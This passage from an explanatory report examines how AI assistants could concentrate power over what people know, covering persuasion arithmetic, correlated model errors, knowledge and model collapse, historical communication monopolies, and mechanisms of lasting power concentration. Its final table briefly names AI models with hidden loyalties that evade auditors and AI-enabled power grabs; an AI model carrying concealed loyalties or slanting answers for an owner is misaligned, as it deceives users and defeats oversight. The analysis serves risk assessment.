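Suppose 10 percent of voters talk to a slanted assistant and each moves 3 points in the same direction on an opinion scale. The average across all voters then moves by 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 points. This level of exposure is realistic, since about 9 percent of people use AI for news in a given week. A shift in opinion doesn't necessarily change a vote, because someone who moves from 20 to 23 still opposes the candidate. But if 3 percent of the exposed voters did switch from one of two candidates to the other, the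 gap between the candidates would change by 0.6 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election.

The result changes a great deal if exposure is wider and all in one direction. Write e for the share of people exposed, s for the shift that a one-sided answer causes, and a and b for the shares of exposed people who hear each side. The average opinion moves by:

e × s × (a − b)

If everyone uses an assistant but 60 percent hear one side and 40 percent the other, the average moves by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points. If everyone hears the same side, it moves by the full 3 points, ten times the shift in the first example. The effects of competing assistants with opposite slants would cancel out on average, although each group of users would still have moved.

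Opposing campaigns that use AI might cancel each other out in the same way, but only if developers let their models argue for both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for. The developer would then influence the outcome even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

Repetition could increase the effect further. If a third of the shift survives each month and people have one such conversation a month, the effect just after a conversation approaches:

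3 / (1 − 1/3) = 4.5 points

With one conversation a week and the same rate of fading, the total effect approaches 12.5. These figures assume that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful because people who already agree can't be persuaded much further and arguments lose their novelty. The formula also treats all of the effect as temporary, but the September 2026 survey found that a small part lasted for months. Nobody knows how effects build up over years of use.

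The influence would also be harder to detect if nearly everyone used the same slanted assistant. Researchers measure persuasion by comparing people who heard a message with people who didn't, and hardly anyone would be left for the second group. A gradual shift of a few points would look like an ordinary change in public opinion, unless the assistant changed suddenly and researchers could compare opinion before and after.

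### Questions nobody asks and sources nobody sees

The conversation experiments measure opinions on a subject chosen in advance. In ordinary use, an assistant also affects which questions occur to people. Someone who asks how to save for retirement may hear about investment funds and never think to ask what fees her own fund charges. She has no opinion about the fees that could change, so a survey of her attitudes before and after the conversation would record no effect.

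*Agenda-setting* is political scientists' term for the influence of news coverage on what people consider important. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), Iyengar, Peters and Kinder showed edited news broadcasts to small groups of New Haven residents over a week. People who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defences came to rate defence as a more important national problem. They also gave defence more weight when they judged the president, without needing to be told what to think of him. An assistant that mentions crime in every answer about a city, and seldom mentions its schools, might have a similar effect, though experiments on television can't show how strong it would be.

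Fact-checking doesn't catch omissions either. The accuracy scores in the persuasion studies cover only the claims a model made, so an answer can score 100 percent and leave out the fact that would have changed the reader's mind. An assistant could correctly list the benefits of a drug its owner sells without mentioning a cheaper one. Outsiders can look for such gaps by comparing several assistants' answers, but only if they already suspect what is missing.

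Readers have difficulty recovering missing sources even when nothing blocks them. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect on how much politically sensitive news the students read, and they had little idea of what they were missing. A second group, who also received temporary encouragement to visit foreign news sites, kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and plans changed substantially.

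## Does reliance on a few models narrow what a society knows?

An assistant's users can end up thinking alike even if nobody steers it. If millions of people get their answers from a handful of models trained on much the same text, they will all encounter the same mistakes and the same frequently suggested ideas. Researchers have found that models from different companies make similar errors and give similar suggestions. It is much less certain that this has already narrowed what any society knows.

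### Advisers who make the same mistakes

Suppose three independent advisers each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and someone follows the majority. The majority is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Asking all three therefore cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. If they all repeat the same model's answer, the rate returns to 10 percent, because they are always wrong together. If they consult the model on half of the questions and think for themselves on the rest, the rate is 6.4 percent. Statisticians call mistakes that tend to occur together *correlated errors*.

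Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

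Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options would tempt anyone, and a mistake in the answer key makes models that answer correctly appear to share an error. The figures also cover only what two models choose when both fail on a question, not how often that happens. Still, someone who checks ChatGPT's answer with Gemini should find a match less reassuring than one between two independent sources.

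### Similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied requests on which people need not agree, such as one for the best metaphor for time, rather than questions with one right answer, such as the boiling point of water. The researchers collected 26,070 of these open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot, chose 100, and put each one to more than 70 models, 50 times per model, with settings that make the answers vary. Software then turned every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two answers have a similarity score of 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

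Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These scores are less striking than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a subject, length and tone. A smaller effect remained, with about 61 percent of the original study's pairs scoring above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas.

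Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model read the metaphors and record what each one compared time to. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups, rivers and weavers, but 90.2 percent of the original answers mentioned a river and only 3.3 percent mentioned weaving. Their description was therefore wrong, and the answers look more alike than it suggested. However, the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study has human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer's team tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of the responses. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

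Users can get more variety by asking for it, though most probably won't. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

Similar models seem to produce similar human writing, even though people can reject or rewrite what a model suggests. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories higher on average, but these stories were about a tenth more similar to one another than the unassisted ones. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reports that people who used ChatGPT in a study by Kosmyna and colleagues also produced much more similar texts. Each writer had a reason to use the tool, and the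 loss of variety showed only when someone compared the texts.

### The range of scientific topics

Something similar may be happening in science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that had used AI methods, then converted papers into embeddings and measured how wide an area random batches covered. Batches of AI papers covered a range 4.63 percent smaller than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Scientists also engaged with one another 22 percent less in AI research.

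Individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI methods need data, so scientists who use them choose subjects with plenty of it. Funding and the earlier popularity of a topic explained almost none of the narrowing.

The abstract's claim that AI "shrinks" the range of topics studied is stronger than the comparison supports. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so even if they were much narrower than the rest, science as a whole would hardly have changed. Most of them used older data-analysis techniques, and the evidence on language models is preliminary. The study therefore suggests what could happen if AI methods became normal, rather than what reliance on a few chatbots has done.

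Assistants could also narrow science by sending everyone to the same papers. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested searches on three topics in cardiology. ChatGPT-5 returned articles with the highest median citation count of any tool (130), and experts judged 90 percent of its articles relevant, the best result overall. Such a tool helps cardiologists, but it makes good papers that nobody has cited yet harder to find.

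### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether narrowing could reinforce itself until a society's shared knowledge disappeared. In their mathematical model, each generation makes decisions that require both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, can't use her specific knowledge of a patient's symptoms without general knowledge of how the disease works.

| Symbol | Meaning |
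|---|---|
| X | The general knowledge that a generation inherits |
| Y | How precisely a person knows her own case |
| e | The effort she puts into learning |
| τ | The accuracy of AI advice about her case |
| I | The number of people who pool what they learn |
| D | How fast general knowledge goes out of date |

Let G be the chance that a judgement is close enough to the truth, which rises with knowledge but by less and less. Leaving out what general knowledge is worth by itself, a person's payoff is:

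k × G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort, with Y = a + b × e + τ

Here k is the value of getting both parts right, a is what she knows about her case at the start, and b is how much she learns per unit of effort. Effort helps her by raising Y. If AI advice has already made Y high, more effort adds little, so people sensibly study less. They are better off today because they make good decisions with less work.

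The harm comes later. People who study their own cases also learn things that others can use. A programmer who tracks down a strange bug repairs her own system and can publish the explanation, but she gets almost none of the benefit to strangers, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. The next generation inherits:

X(next) = 1 / (D + 1/(X + c × I × e))

where c is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields. When people make less effort, X falls. Since X multiplies the payoff from knowing one's own case, the next generation has even less reason to learn.

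Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when its payoff falls. Let ε be the percentage fall in effort for a 1 percent fall in payoff. When the stock of knowledge, X, is very small, the effort needed to maintain it shrinks in proportion to X², while the effort people choose shrinks in proportion to X^(ε/2). The threshold between recovery and collapse is therefore ε = 4. For example, if the stock halves, maintaining it takes a quarter as much effort. People still make half as much effort as before if ε is 2, so knowledge recovers, but only an eighth as much if ε is 6, so it keeps shrinking.

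Below that line, better AI advice lowers the stock of knowledge without starting a collapse. Above it, a society loses all its general knowledge unless it starts with enough, and better advice raises the amount it needs. Beyond a critical value of τ, every society ends with no general knowledge, so its doctors have excellent information about each patient's symptoms but don't know how to use it.

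Pooling knowledge more widely always helps in the model, because each person's effort then teaches more people. Rules that require a minimum of learning, such as years of medical training, make effort depend less on its payoff. A regulator could also suspend personal AI advice until knowledge recovered and then cap the accuracy of that advice, although this would be hard to justify to a patient who got worse advice. If AI can produce new general knowledge itself, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero. That is most realistic in games and formal mathematics, where software can check the results.

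*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured ε, on which the conclusion depends, and that the basic model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. It also notes that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. It accepts that AI can harm shared knowledge, and cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Some of the missing posts may have been questions that others had already answered. Robbins, in the blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model's generations never overlap, so the old can't teach the young. The model gives a coherent reason to worry about fields where people learn mainly by solving their own problems, but it can't show how likely a collapse is.

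### Training on text that models wrote

The models themselves could also lose knowledge as they learn from a web that earlier models helped to write. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained repeatedly on its predecessors' output gets worse, a process known as *model collapse*. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a small town's flood, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the flood is:

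0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on those pages, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it never learns about the flood, and none of its successors can recover it. Common facts survive many more rounds of training.

Shumailov's experiments mostly replaced the human text with machine text in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that adding the machine text to the original data instead prevented the collapse. Earlier work had shown that, in a simple statistical case, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that adding to the data keeps the error below about 1.64 times that of the first round, however many rounds follow.

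Developers keep their old data, so complete collapse is unlikely, but adding new text can still dilute rare material. If ten rounds each add as much text as the original collection and none of the new text mentions the flood, the flood's share falls from one page in 1,000 to one in 11,000. Old data also can't supply human accounts of new events if people stop writing them.

### The majority's way of knowing

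The legal scholars Abiri and Towfigh argue that minorities lose most from this kind of averaging. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first train models on the internet, where the languages and assumptions of the global majority dominate. Training then blends this text into billions of parameters that nobody can trace back to their sources. Finally, post-training changes the model's output but not the knowledge stored in its parameters. The majority's way of reasoning becomes the default from which every other way departs.

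A default answer can make a majority larger. Suppose 70 percent of the texts on a question take one view and 30 percent take another. If readers each pick a text at random, they will split in about the same proportions. If they instead ask an assistant that always gives the most likely answer, they will all get the majority view. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that a single fluent answer hides the disagreement among its sources.

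A religious or minority-language school can choose its own books, but it can't afford to train a leading model. Abiri and Towfigh argue that if it uses an assistant to plan lessons, it also brings in the majority's assumptions. Quality also varies by language. In one test they cite, the best models answered 80.7 percent of questions correctly in English and 57 percent in Yoruba. Discrimination law offers little help because it requires a particular decision or rule to strike down, and here there isn't one. They conclude that the law should regulate how developers choose training data and train their models.

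Abiri and Towfigh's claim that training makes the default irreversible is too strong. A few thousand Chinese state articles were enough to change Llama 2's answers about China, and they list methods that could help minorities, such as linking a large model to small ones trained by particular communities. The default also depends on the language. Much of the political text in Chinese comes from the state, so the default there may be the government's view, whatever most people think. Their argument is most convincing for groups that have written little and can't pay for a model of their own.

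### What people gain

Relying on a shared model can still leave people better informed. If the model is wrong 2 percent of the time, its users do better on average than people who follow the majority of three independent advisers, each with a 10 percent error rate. Many people never had three advisers. But the model's users all make the same mistakes. When independent advisers err, other people have usually got the answer right and can object.

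A society can also know less as a whole even though each of its members knows more. If ten people each know five ideas that none of the others know, the group knows 50. If an assistant then teaches each of them eight ideas from the same list of ten, and they forget the old ones, each person knows more than before but the group knows at most ten. How much this matters depends on the subject. A country loses nothing if everyone learns the same correct dose of ibuprofen, but it may lose a lot if all its economists consider only the same three explanations of a recession.

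Translation and help with writing counteract this narrowing by letting more people contribute. *AI in transplantation*, a journal editorial, cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million scientific papers, which estimated that language models had modified up to 22 percent of abstracts in computer science and about 9 percent in the life sciences. The share was highest among authors from regions where English isn't the main language. Their prose may sound more alike, but some of their findings might never have reached English-speaking readers without this help. The analysis doesn't show how many would have gone unpublished.

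Personalisation adds variety too, since two people with different illnesses get different advice. It may not add variety of viewpoint, because the same AI model can apply the same assumptions to each person's circumstances. In Acemoglu's model, good personal advice also gives people less reason to learn.

### Do several competing firms help?

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated job market. Twenty models rated real CVs against job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms use one model, 75 percent of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms choose applicants independently at random, about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) get no interview. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got no interview.

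Variety among models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than full independence would have. Twenty firms with different models excluded about as many people as five or six independent firms would have (0.75⁵ is 24 percent and 0.75⁶ is 18 percent). Some of the agreement is desirable, since good employers should often reject the same unsuitable people, but some will be shared misjudgement, and an applicant whom the models underrate has few other places to try.

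Counting companies can thus overstate how many separate judgements the public can draw on. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may converge because developers share sources of data or train on one another's output, though they didn't test either explanation. Competition does little to change either practice. It may even add to the convergence if every company seeks the highest score on the same tests, since the most accurate models make the most similar mistakes.

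Competition protects better against deliberate steering than against shared mistakes. Users who compare assistants may notice when one owner changes its assistant's answers, but comparing won't reveal a mistake that all the assistants learned from the same pages.

More varied training data would help with those. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse systems that combine what people know and feed it back to them. They prove that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. This is another theoretical result, but it is consistent with the job-market simulation. Two assistants built on different archives could offer more independent checks than ten built on the same copy of the web.

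## Did earlier controllers of communication keep their power?

Most well-known controllers of communication eventually lost their power, but several kept it for longer than a human lifetime. A single company dominated the American telegraph for decades, the papacy kept a list of banned books for four centuries, and Chinese governments examined future officials on the same commentaries for nearly six centuries. All of them affected what people could print, read or study, but the evidence that they changed what people believed is weaker.

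### Innis and the margins

Harold Innis (1894–1952), a Canadian economic historian, used the term *monopoly of knowledge* for cases where a group keeps power because it controls the main medium of communication of its time. In ancient Egypt, the script took years of apprenticeship to learn, so priests and scribes had little competition.

Innis expected outsiders to break such monopolies. A group that benefits from a medium has little reason to change it, and its thinking grows rigid. The people it excludes are more likely to try another medium, and they tend to live where its control is weakest. European monasteries, for example, copied books on parchment, but paper was cheaper and let merchants and town copyists make books without the monasteries. Printing, which also used paper, then spread.

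This account explains why a monopoly might end but not when. It also holds only if the old group cannot control the new medium. Innis didn't expect the next controllers to be any better, and he thought the newspapers and broadcasters of his own day had built a new monopoly that kept people's attention on the present.

### The telegraph and the Associated Press

Early telegraph lines carried one message at a time, so anyone using a line kept everyone else off it. Reporters sometimes reached the office days before the news they expected and held the line by paying to send whole books of the Bible until it came, according to Times Higher Education's *The telegraphed dailies* (1995). Telegraph companies responded by limiting each customer to 15 minutes when others were waiting. That rule, and the cost of hiring special trains and steamboats, led six New York newspapers to pool their reporting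 in 1846. Their agency grew into the Associated Press (AP).

Blondheim's *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (2004) traces the long debate in Congress over AP and Western Union, the largest telegraph company. By 1866, Western Union had bought or merged with its main competitors and controlled more than 90 percent of the telegraph business. Few Americans sent telegrams and fewer had heard of AP, but Blondheim notes that nearly everyone who could read saw AP's dispatches in the paper every day.

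AP and Western Union were close allies from 1867 to 1881, according to *News Over the Wires*, Blevins's summary of Blondheim's book. Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* describes an exclusive contract and shared offices in New York. AP got low rates, and in return it protected Western Union from criticism in the press. A newspaper outside AP had no comparable source of national news. In the 1880s AP also secretly agreed to supply exclusive news to certain regional agencies and shut out others, in return for a kickback.

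Opponents wanted the government to take over AP, partly to stop it from discriminating between newspapers. The evidence that AP excluded competitors is much better than the evidence that it cut off papers for criticising it. One reason is that AP has no corporate archives from the period, according to *“Poisoned at the Source”?* (2003), a study of the four agencies that supplied most of the world's telegraphic news.

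That study also shows how a government could influence an agency it didn't own. In the summer of 1905, a year of revolution, the Russian government was paying the French agency Havas 5,000 francs a month. In December, Havas complained to its correspondent in St Petersburg that his telegrams were too pessimistic and asked for facts without commentary. The study concludes that the agencies filtered and diluted the news more than they poisoned it.

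### Did they decide the 1876 election?

In the US presidential election of 1876, the Democrat Samuel Tilden won 184 electoral votes, one short of victory, and the Republican Rutherford Hayes won 165. Both parties claimed the other 20, which all eventually went to Hayes. New America (2010), presenting a review of the legal scholar Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch*, repeats the strongest version of the charge against Western Union and AP, that they joined forces to throw the election to Hayes. Lasar (2011) alleges that Western Union secretly passed Democrats' telegrams to AP's general agent, who sent the information on to the Hayes camp. But Lasar gets the agent's name wrong, and a claim this serious needs better evidence.

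*Disputed Election* (Hoogenboom, 1995) attributes Hayes's victory mostly to politicians. Hayes went to bed on election night thinking he had lost. Daniel Sickles, a Republican general, saw that four states could still win him the election and telegraphed party leaders there to hold them. The managing editor of the New York Times, also a Republican, then told the party about AP dispatches reporting that Hayes had won Florida and Oregon.

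State boards with the power to throw out votes settled the result of the 1876 presidential election, and neither Western Union nor AP controlled them. Louisiana's all-Republican board rejected 15,000 votes, 13,000 of them Democratic, which turned an unofficial Tilden lead of 6,300 into a win for Hayes. Hoogenboom believes the board's chairman was selling the decision. Both parties committed fraud, and Democrats had used violence to keep black voters from the polls.

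AP's bias is the best-supported part of the charge. According to Blevins's summary, Blondheim found that AP's coverage was extremely favourable to Hayes while it claimed to be objective. But Hayes won by one electoral vote, so almost any help could have made the difference. Even if AP's coverage did, that doesn't show it could have swung an ordinary election.

Besides withholding and steering communications, Western Union could read its customers' messages. According to History News Network, the company kept a copy of every telegram, which anyone with a contact inside might see. This access did not always help Republicans' reputation or hurt only Democrats' plans. Telegrams leaked from the company's files a few years later showed that Democrats had also tried to bribe the boards, American Heritage reports.

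### How the two monopolies ended

Historians disagree about how much Congress weakened Western Union. The Telegraph Act of 1866 was meant to encourage new competitors. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, accepts that the act had limited aims but thinks the debate behind it was a bold response to a new kind of monopoly. Honsowetz, in *Impact of Federal Preemption on Competition in the United States Telegraph Market*, argues that the act worked, because competitors used it to build lines. An attempt to nationalise the telegraph under the Post Office failed, according to *Western Union*, an entry in ETHW, an online history of engineering.

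The telephone did more damage to Western Union. The company turned down Alexander Graham Bell's patents for $100,000 and later failed to buy them for $25 million. According to Hochfelder (2011), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, historians usually date Western Union's decline from an 1879 contract that left the telephone business to Bell. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, also cite patent lawsuits and an attack by the financier Jay Gould. They note that the Bell company eventually absorbed Western Union, so one closed system replaced another.

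The sociologist Paul Starr argues in The American Prospect (2011) that Bell's monopoly did little harm to free expression, because the law required the company to carry everyone's messages without discrimination. The US Post Office was also a monopoly, yet Congress made it subsidise the delivery of newspapers whatever their politics. On this view, the rules for a network can matter more than the number of firms that run it.

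AP's power to exclude lasted much longer than Western Union's dominance. Its members could veto a local competitor's application until 1900, when the Supreme Court of Illinois held that AP was restraining trade. AP reorganised in New York and replaced the veto with a "right of protest", which only a four-fifths vote of all members could overrule. Under the rules of 1942, a newcomer needed a majority vote if its local competitor objected, and had to pay 10 percent of everything its competitors had paid AP since 1900. For a morning paper in New York, this came to more than $1.4 million.

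By then, 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, with 83 percent of the circulation, had agreed not to supply news to anyone outside AP. In *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that these rules broke competition law even though other agencies existed. AP had argued that the First Amendment protected it, but Justice Hugo Black wrote, "Freedom to publish means freedom for all and not for some." AP could still choose its members, but it could no longer let existing members keep out their competitors. The judgment ended this power to withhold news almost a century after AP's founding, but placed no limit on what AP wrote.

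### Licences and banned books in Europe

Early modern rulers tried to control what was printed by controlling the presses. In 1557 the English Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search for illegal presses. The two cooperated because the guild wanted to keep out competitors and the Crown wanted to keep out heresy and sedition. From 1586 only London, Oxford and Cambridge could have presses, and churchmen had to approve most books before publication.

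These rules kept the number of printers small, but they couldn't stop imports. William Tyndale had already used this route in 1526, when he printed his banned English New Testament in the German city of Worms and had it smuggled into England. The bishop of London bought up copies to burn, and a Tudor chronicler claimed that the money paid for the next edition.

Licensing at home did limit printing. In 1641 Parliament abolished the court that enforced the rules. Licensing collapsed, and English printers issued several times as many titles in 1642 as in 1640. Parliament soon brought licensing back, then let it lapse in 1695. The House of Commons gave mostly commercial reasons for ending it, such as the guild's monopoly and the damage customs delays did to imported books, and did not argue for a free press in general.

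The Catholic Church issued its first Index of Prohibited Books for the whole Church in 1559. It also demanded changes to some books, and in 1620 it published a list of corrections to Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich examined about 600 surviving copies and found that owners had corrected most of those then in Italy but very few elsewhere. The Church relied on local rulers and clergy to enforce the Index, and many outside Italy did not.

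*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) compares Galileo's trial with content moderation by today's platforms and finds strong similarities, including highly centralised gatekeeping. What happened to Galileo's books makes the comparison less alarming. The Inquisition banned his *Dialogue* in 1633, after Church censors had licensed it, but a Latin edition came out in Strasbourg within two years. A Dutch firm published his next book in Leiden in 1638. Some banned books even benefited from the attention, as Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used the Church's lists of banned books as a guide to what to collect.

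The ban still mattered to people who lived under it. Galileo spent the rest of his life under house arrest, and the *Dialogue* stayed on the Index until 1835. Some historians blame censorship for the decline of Italian science, while others point out that scholars could get permission to read banned books and that research continued. The Church abolished the Index only in 1966, long after most readers had stopped obeying it.

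Officials could also refuse to enforce the rules. In France, Malesherbes, who ran the royal censorship office, sympathised with the *Encyclopédie*'s contributors. When the Crown ordered the seizure of its manuscripts in 1752, Malesherbes is said to have warned its editor, Denis Diderot, and hidden the manuscripts in his own house. The Crown depended on officials like him to enforce its rules, whereas a government using AI might not.

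### China's examinations

The Chinese state's way of organising knowledge lasted longer. From 1315, with some interruptions, candidates for high office had to explain the Confucian classics in line with the commentaries of Zhu Xi, a philosopher who died in 1200. An earlier government had condemned his teaching as false. Three dynasties, two of them founded by foreign conquerors, kept his commentaries as the standard until 1905.

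The examinations mainly gave the state power to steer what people studied. People could still read other books, and a large commercial trade printed novels, medical guides and religious works. But ambitious families wanted their sons to pass, so they taught them what the examiners would ask. Benjamin Elman, a historian of the examinations, describes them as a partnership between the dynasty and the educated elite. The state paid for the tests, while families paid for most of the years of study. Degrees brought status and legal privileges even to men who never held office, so the people best able to challenge the syllabus had the most to lose by doing so. New rulers kept the system because it supplied trained officials and won over the local elite.

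The dynasty also used its power over libraries. In the 1770s the Qianlong emperor ordered a collection of the best Chinese books. His scholars copied about 3,500 works and described thousands more in a catalogue. Meanwhile, officials destroyed between 2,000 and 3,000 others, especially those hostile to the ruling Manchus. Some banned works survived in Japan, and revolutionaries reprinted them around 1900.

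As Innis would expect, a challenge came from the margins, but it failed. Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed the examinations, took up ideas from a Christian pamphlet and led a rebellion that lasted from 1850 to 1864 and killed millions of people. The examinations continued for another four decades. Defeats by Japan and the Western powers finally convinced senior officials that the country needed modern schools, and the court itself abolished the examinations.

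Historians disagree about how far the syllabus shaped what educated people thought. Older accounts blame it for holding back Chinese science. Elman and others show that many scholars studied astronomy, mathematics and medicine anyway, and that some openly criticised Zhu Xi's readings of the classics.

### Five endings and no rate

| Controller | What it controlled | Main power | How long | What ended it |
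|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Union | Telegraph lines | Withhold | Dominant from 1866, in decline after 1879 | New technology, lawsuits and a financier |
| Associated Press | Shared news reports | Withhold and steer | Exclusion of competitors until 1945 | Law |
| English Crown and Stationers | Printing presses | Withhold | 1557–1695, with gaps | Political collapse in 1641, then a lapsed law |
| Papal Index | Permission to print and read | Withhold, and steer through corrections | 1559–1966 | Foreign printers and uncooperative officials, then the Church itself |
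| Chinese examinations | The syllabus for office | Steer | 1315–1905, with gaps | Military defeat and reform by the court |

Wu's *The Master Switch* generalises from such cases that open information industries close under a few owners and later open again. Starr objects that Wu offers no mechanism for this pattern and relies on twentieth-century American industries, and that some industries, such as book publishing, don't fit it. Decherney and colleagues add that even the telephone's history includes several kinds of opening and closing.

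The same objection applies to these five cases, which are famous partly because they lasted long or ended dramatically. The count also depends on definitions. AP could count as one case or three, since it changed its rules after each legal challenge. A censorship system still operating today would have no end date.

Even a random sample of five would reveal little. Suppose that 45 percent of all such systems never ended. The chance that five chosen at random had all ended would be:

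0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, it is just about plausible that all five systems would have ended even if nearly half of such systems were permanent. The real uncertainty is greater, because the controllers who destroyed their opponents' writings most thoroughly would have left historians the fewest records.

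## Why might this power become irreversible?

Nobody can observe that a government or company will keep its power for ever, so it is more useful to ask how likely it is to lose that power in a given period. If the chance of reversal is r per decade and stays the same, the chance that the arrangement survives n decades is:

S = (1 − r)ⁿ

If a regime has a 20 percent chance of being reversed each decade, it has an 11 percent chance of surviving a century, and half of such regimes are gone after about 31 years. If the chance is 2 percent, 82 percent survive a century and half last more than 340 years. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, quotes a stricter standard that requires a feature of the world to be very likely to persist for a very long time. A regime would need a reversal rate of about 0.1 percent per decade to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

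Evidence that a regime is durable would also arrive late. Suppose a new regime is equally likely to have a 20 percent or a 2 percent chance of ending each decade. If it survives a century, the probability that it has the lower rate rises from 50 to 88 percent, but by then several generations have lived under it.

A regime's chance of ending in a given decade combines several ways it could end, such as defeat by a rival, a split at the top, a general strike, a leader's death or a new technology. If there were five independent ways, each with a chance of about 4.4 percent per decade, the regime would have a 20 percent chance of ending each decade. If AI prevented four of them, the regime would still have a 36 percent chance of ending within a century. A convincing case for irreversibility therefore needs several mechanisms that work together, or one that prevents several of these endings at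 once.

| Mechanism | Way out it could block | Evidence so far | Forecast it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Rivals catch up | Weak: leads have been short | Progress speeds up sharply and rivals can't copy it |
| Less need for people | Strikes, mutinies and refusals | Indirect, from oil states | AI can do most work, including soldiers' |
| Hidden loyalties | Insiders and auditors intervene | Simple, easily detected examples | Loyalties become hard to find and pass between models |
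| Preserved goals | Leaders die and successors change course | Exact copying of digital files | AI can run institutions for centuries |
| Loss of independent checks | People notice the problem | Mixed data from chatbot use | People come to rely on AI for most of what they know |

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, worries most about combinations of the three routes to it: power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's understanding. For example, a company that grows very rich can buy political influence, and it will meet less resistance if the public gets its news from the company's AI assistant.

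### A lead in AI research

Writers on the subject use the term *intelligence explosion* for a very fast version of the loop in which a developer's models help to build better ones. Such an explosion could make a small lead much more valuable without making it any longer. If capability doubles every D months and a rival is L months behind, the leader's advantage is:

2^(L/D)

A rival six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's capability if capability doubles once a year, but less than 2 percent if it doubles every month. When progress slows again, the leader's advantage shrinks. To keep its advantage, the leader must therefore use the fast period to stop rivals from catching up, perhaps by cutting off their chips or gaining control of a government.

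This is a simplification, since no single number measures capability, and developers' leads over one another have so far been short. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. It also accepts that the feedback may be weak, or that AI may reach a ceiling in important skills such as persuasion.

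Wealth could make a lead last. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world", one country or company grows so much faster than the rest that it ends up with nearly all the world's output. A country that starts with half of world output and grows by 30 percent a year, while the rest grows by 3 percent, would have 99 percent after about 20 years. At 5 percent growth, it would take about 240 years. No country now has more than about a quarter of world output. 80,000 Hours adds that the leader would have to forgo some gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading throughout that time.

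### Doing without people

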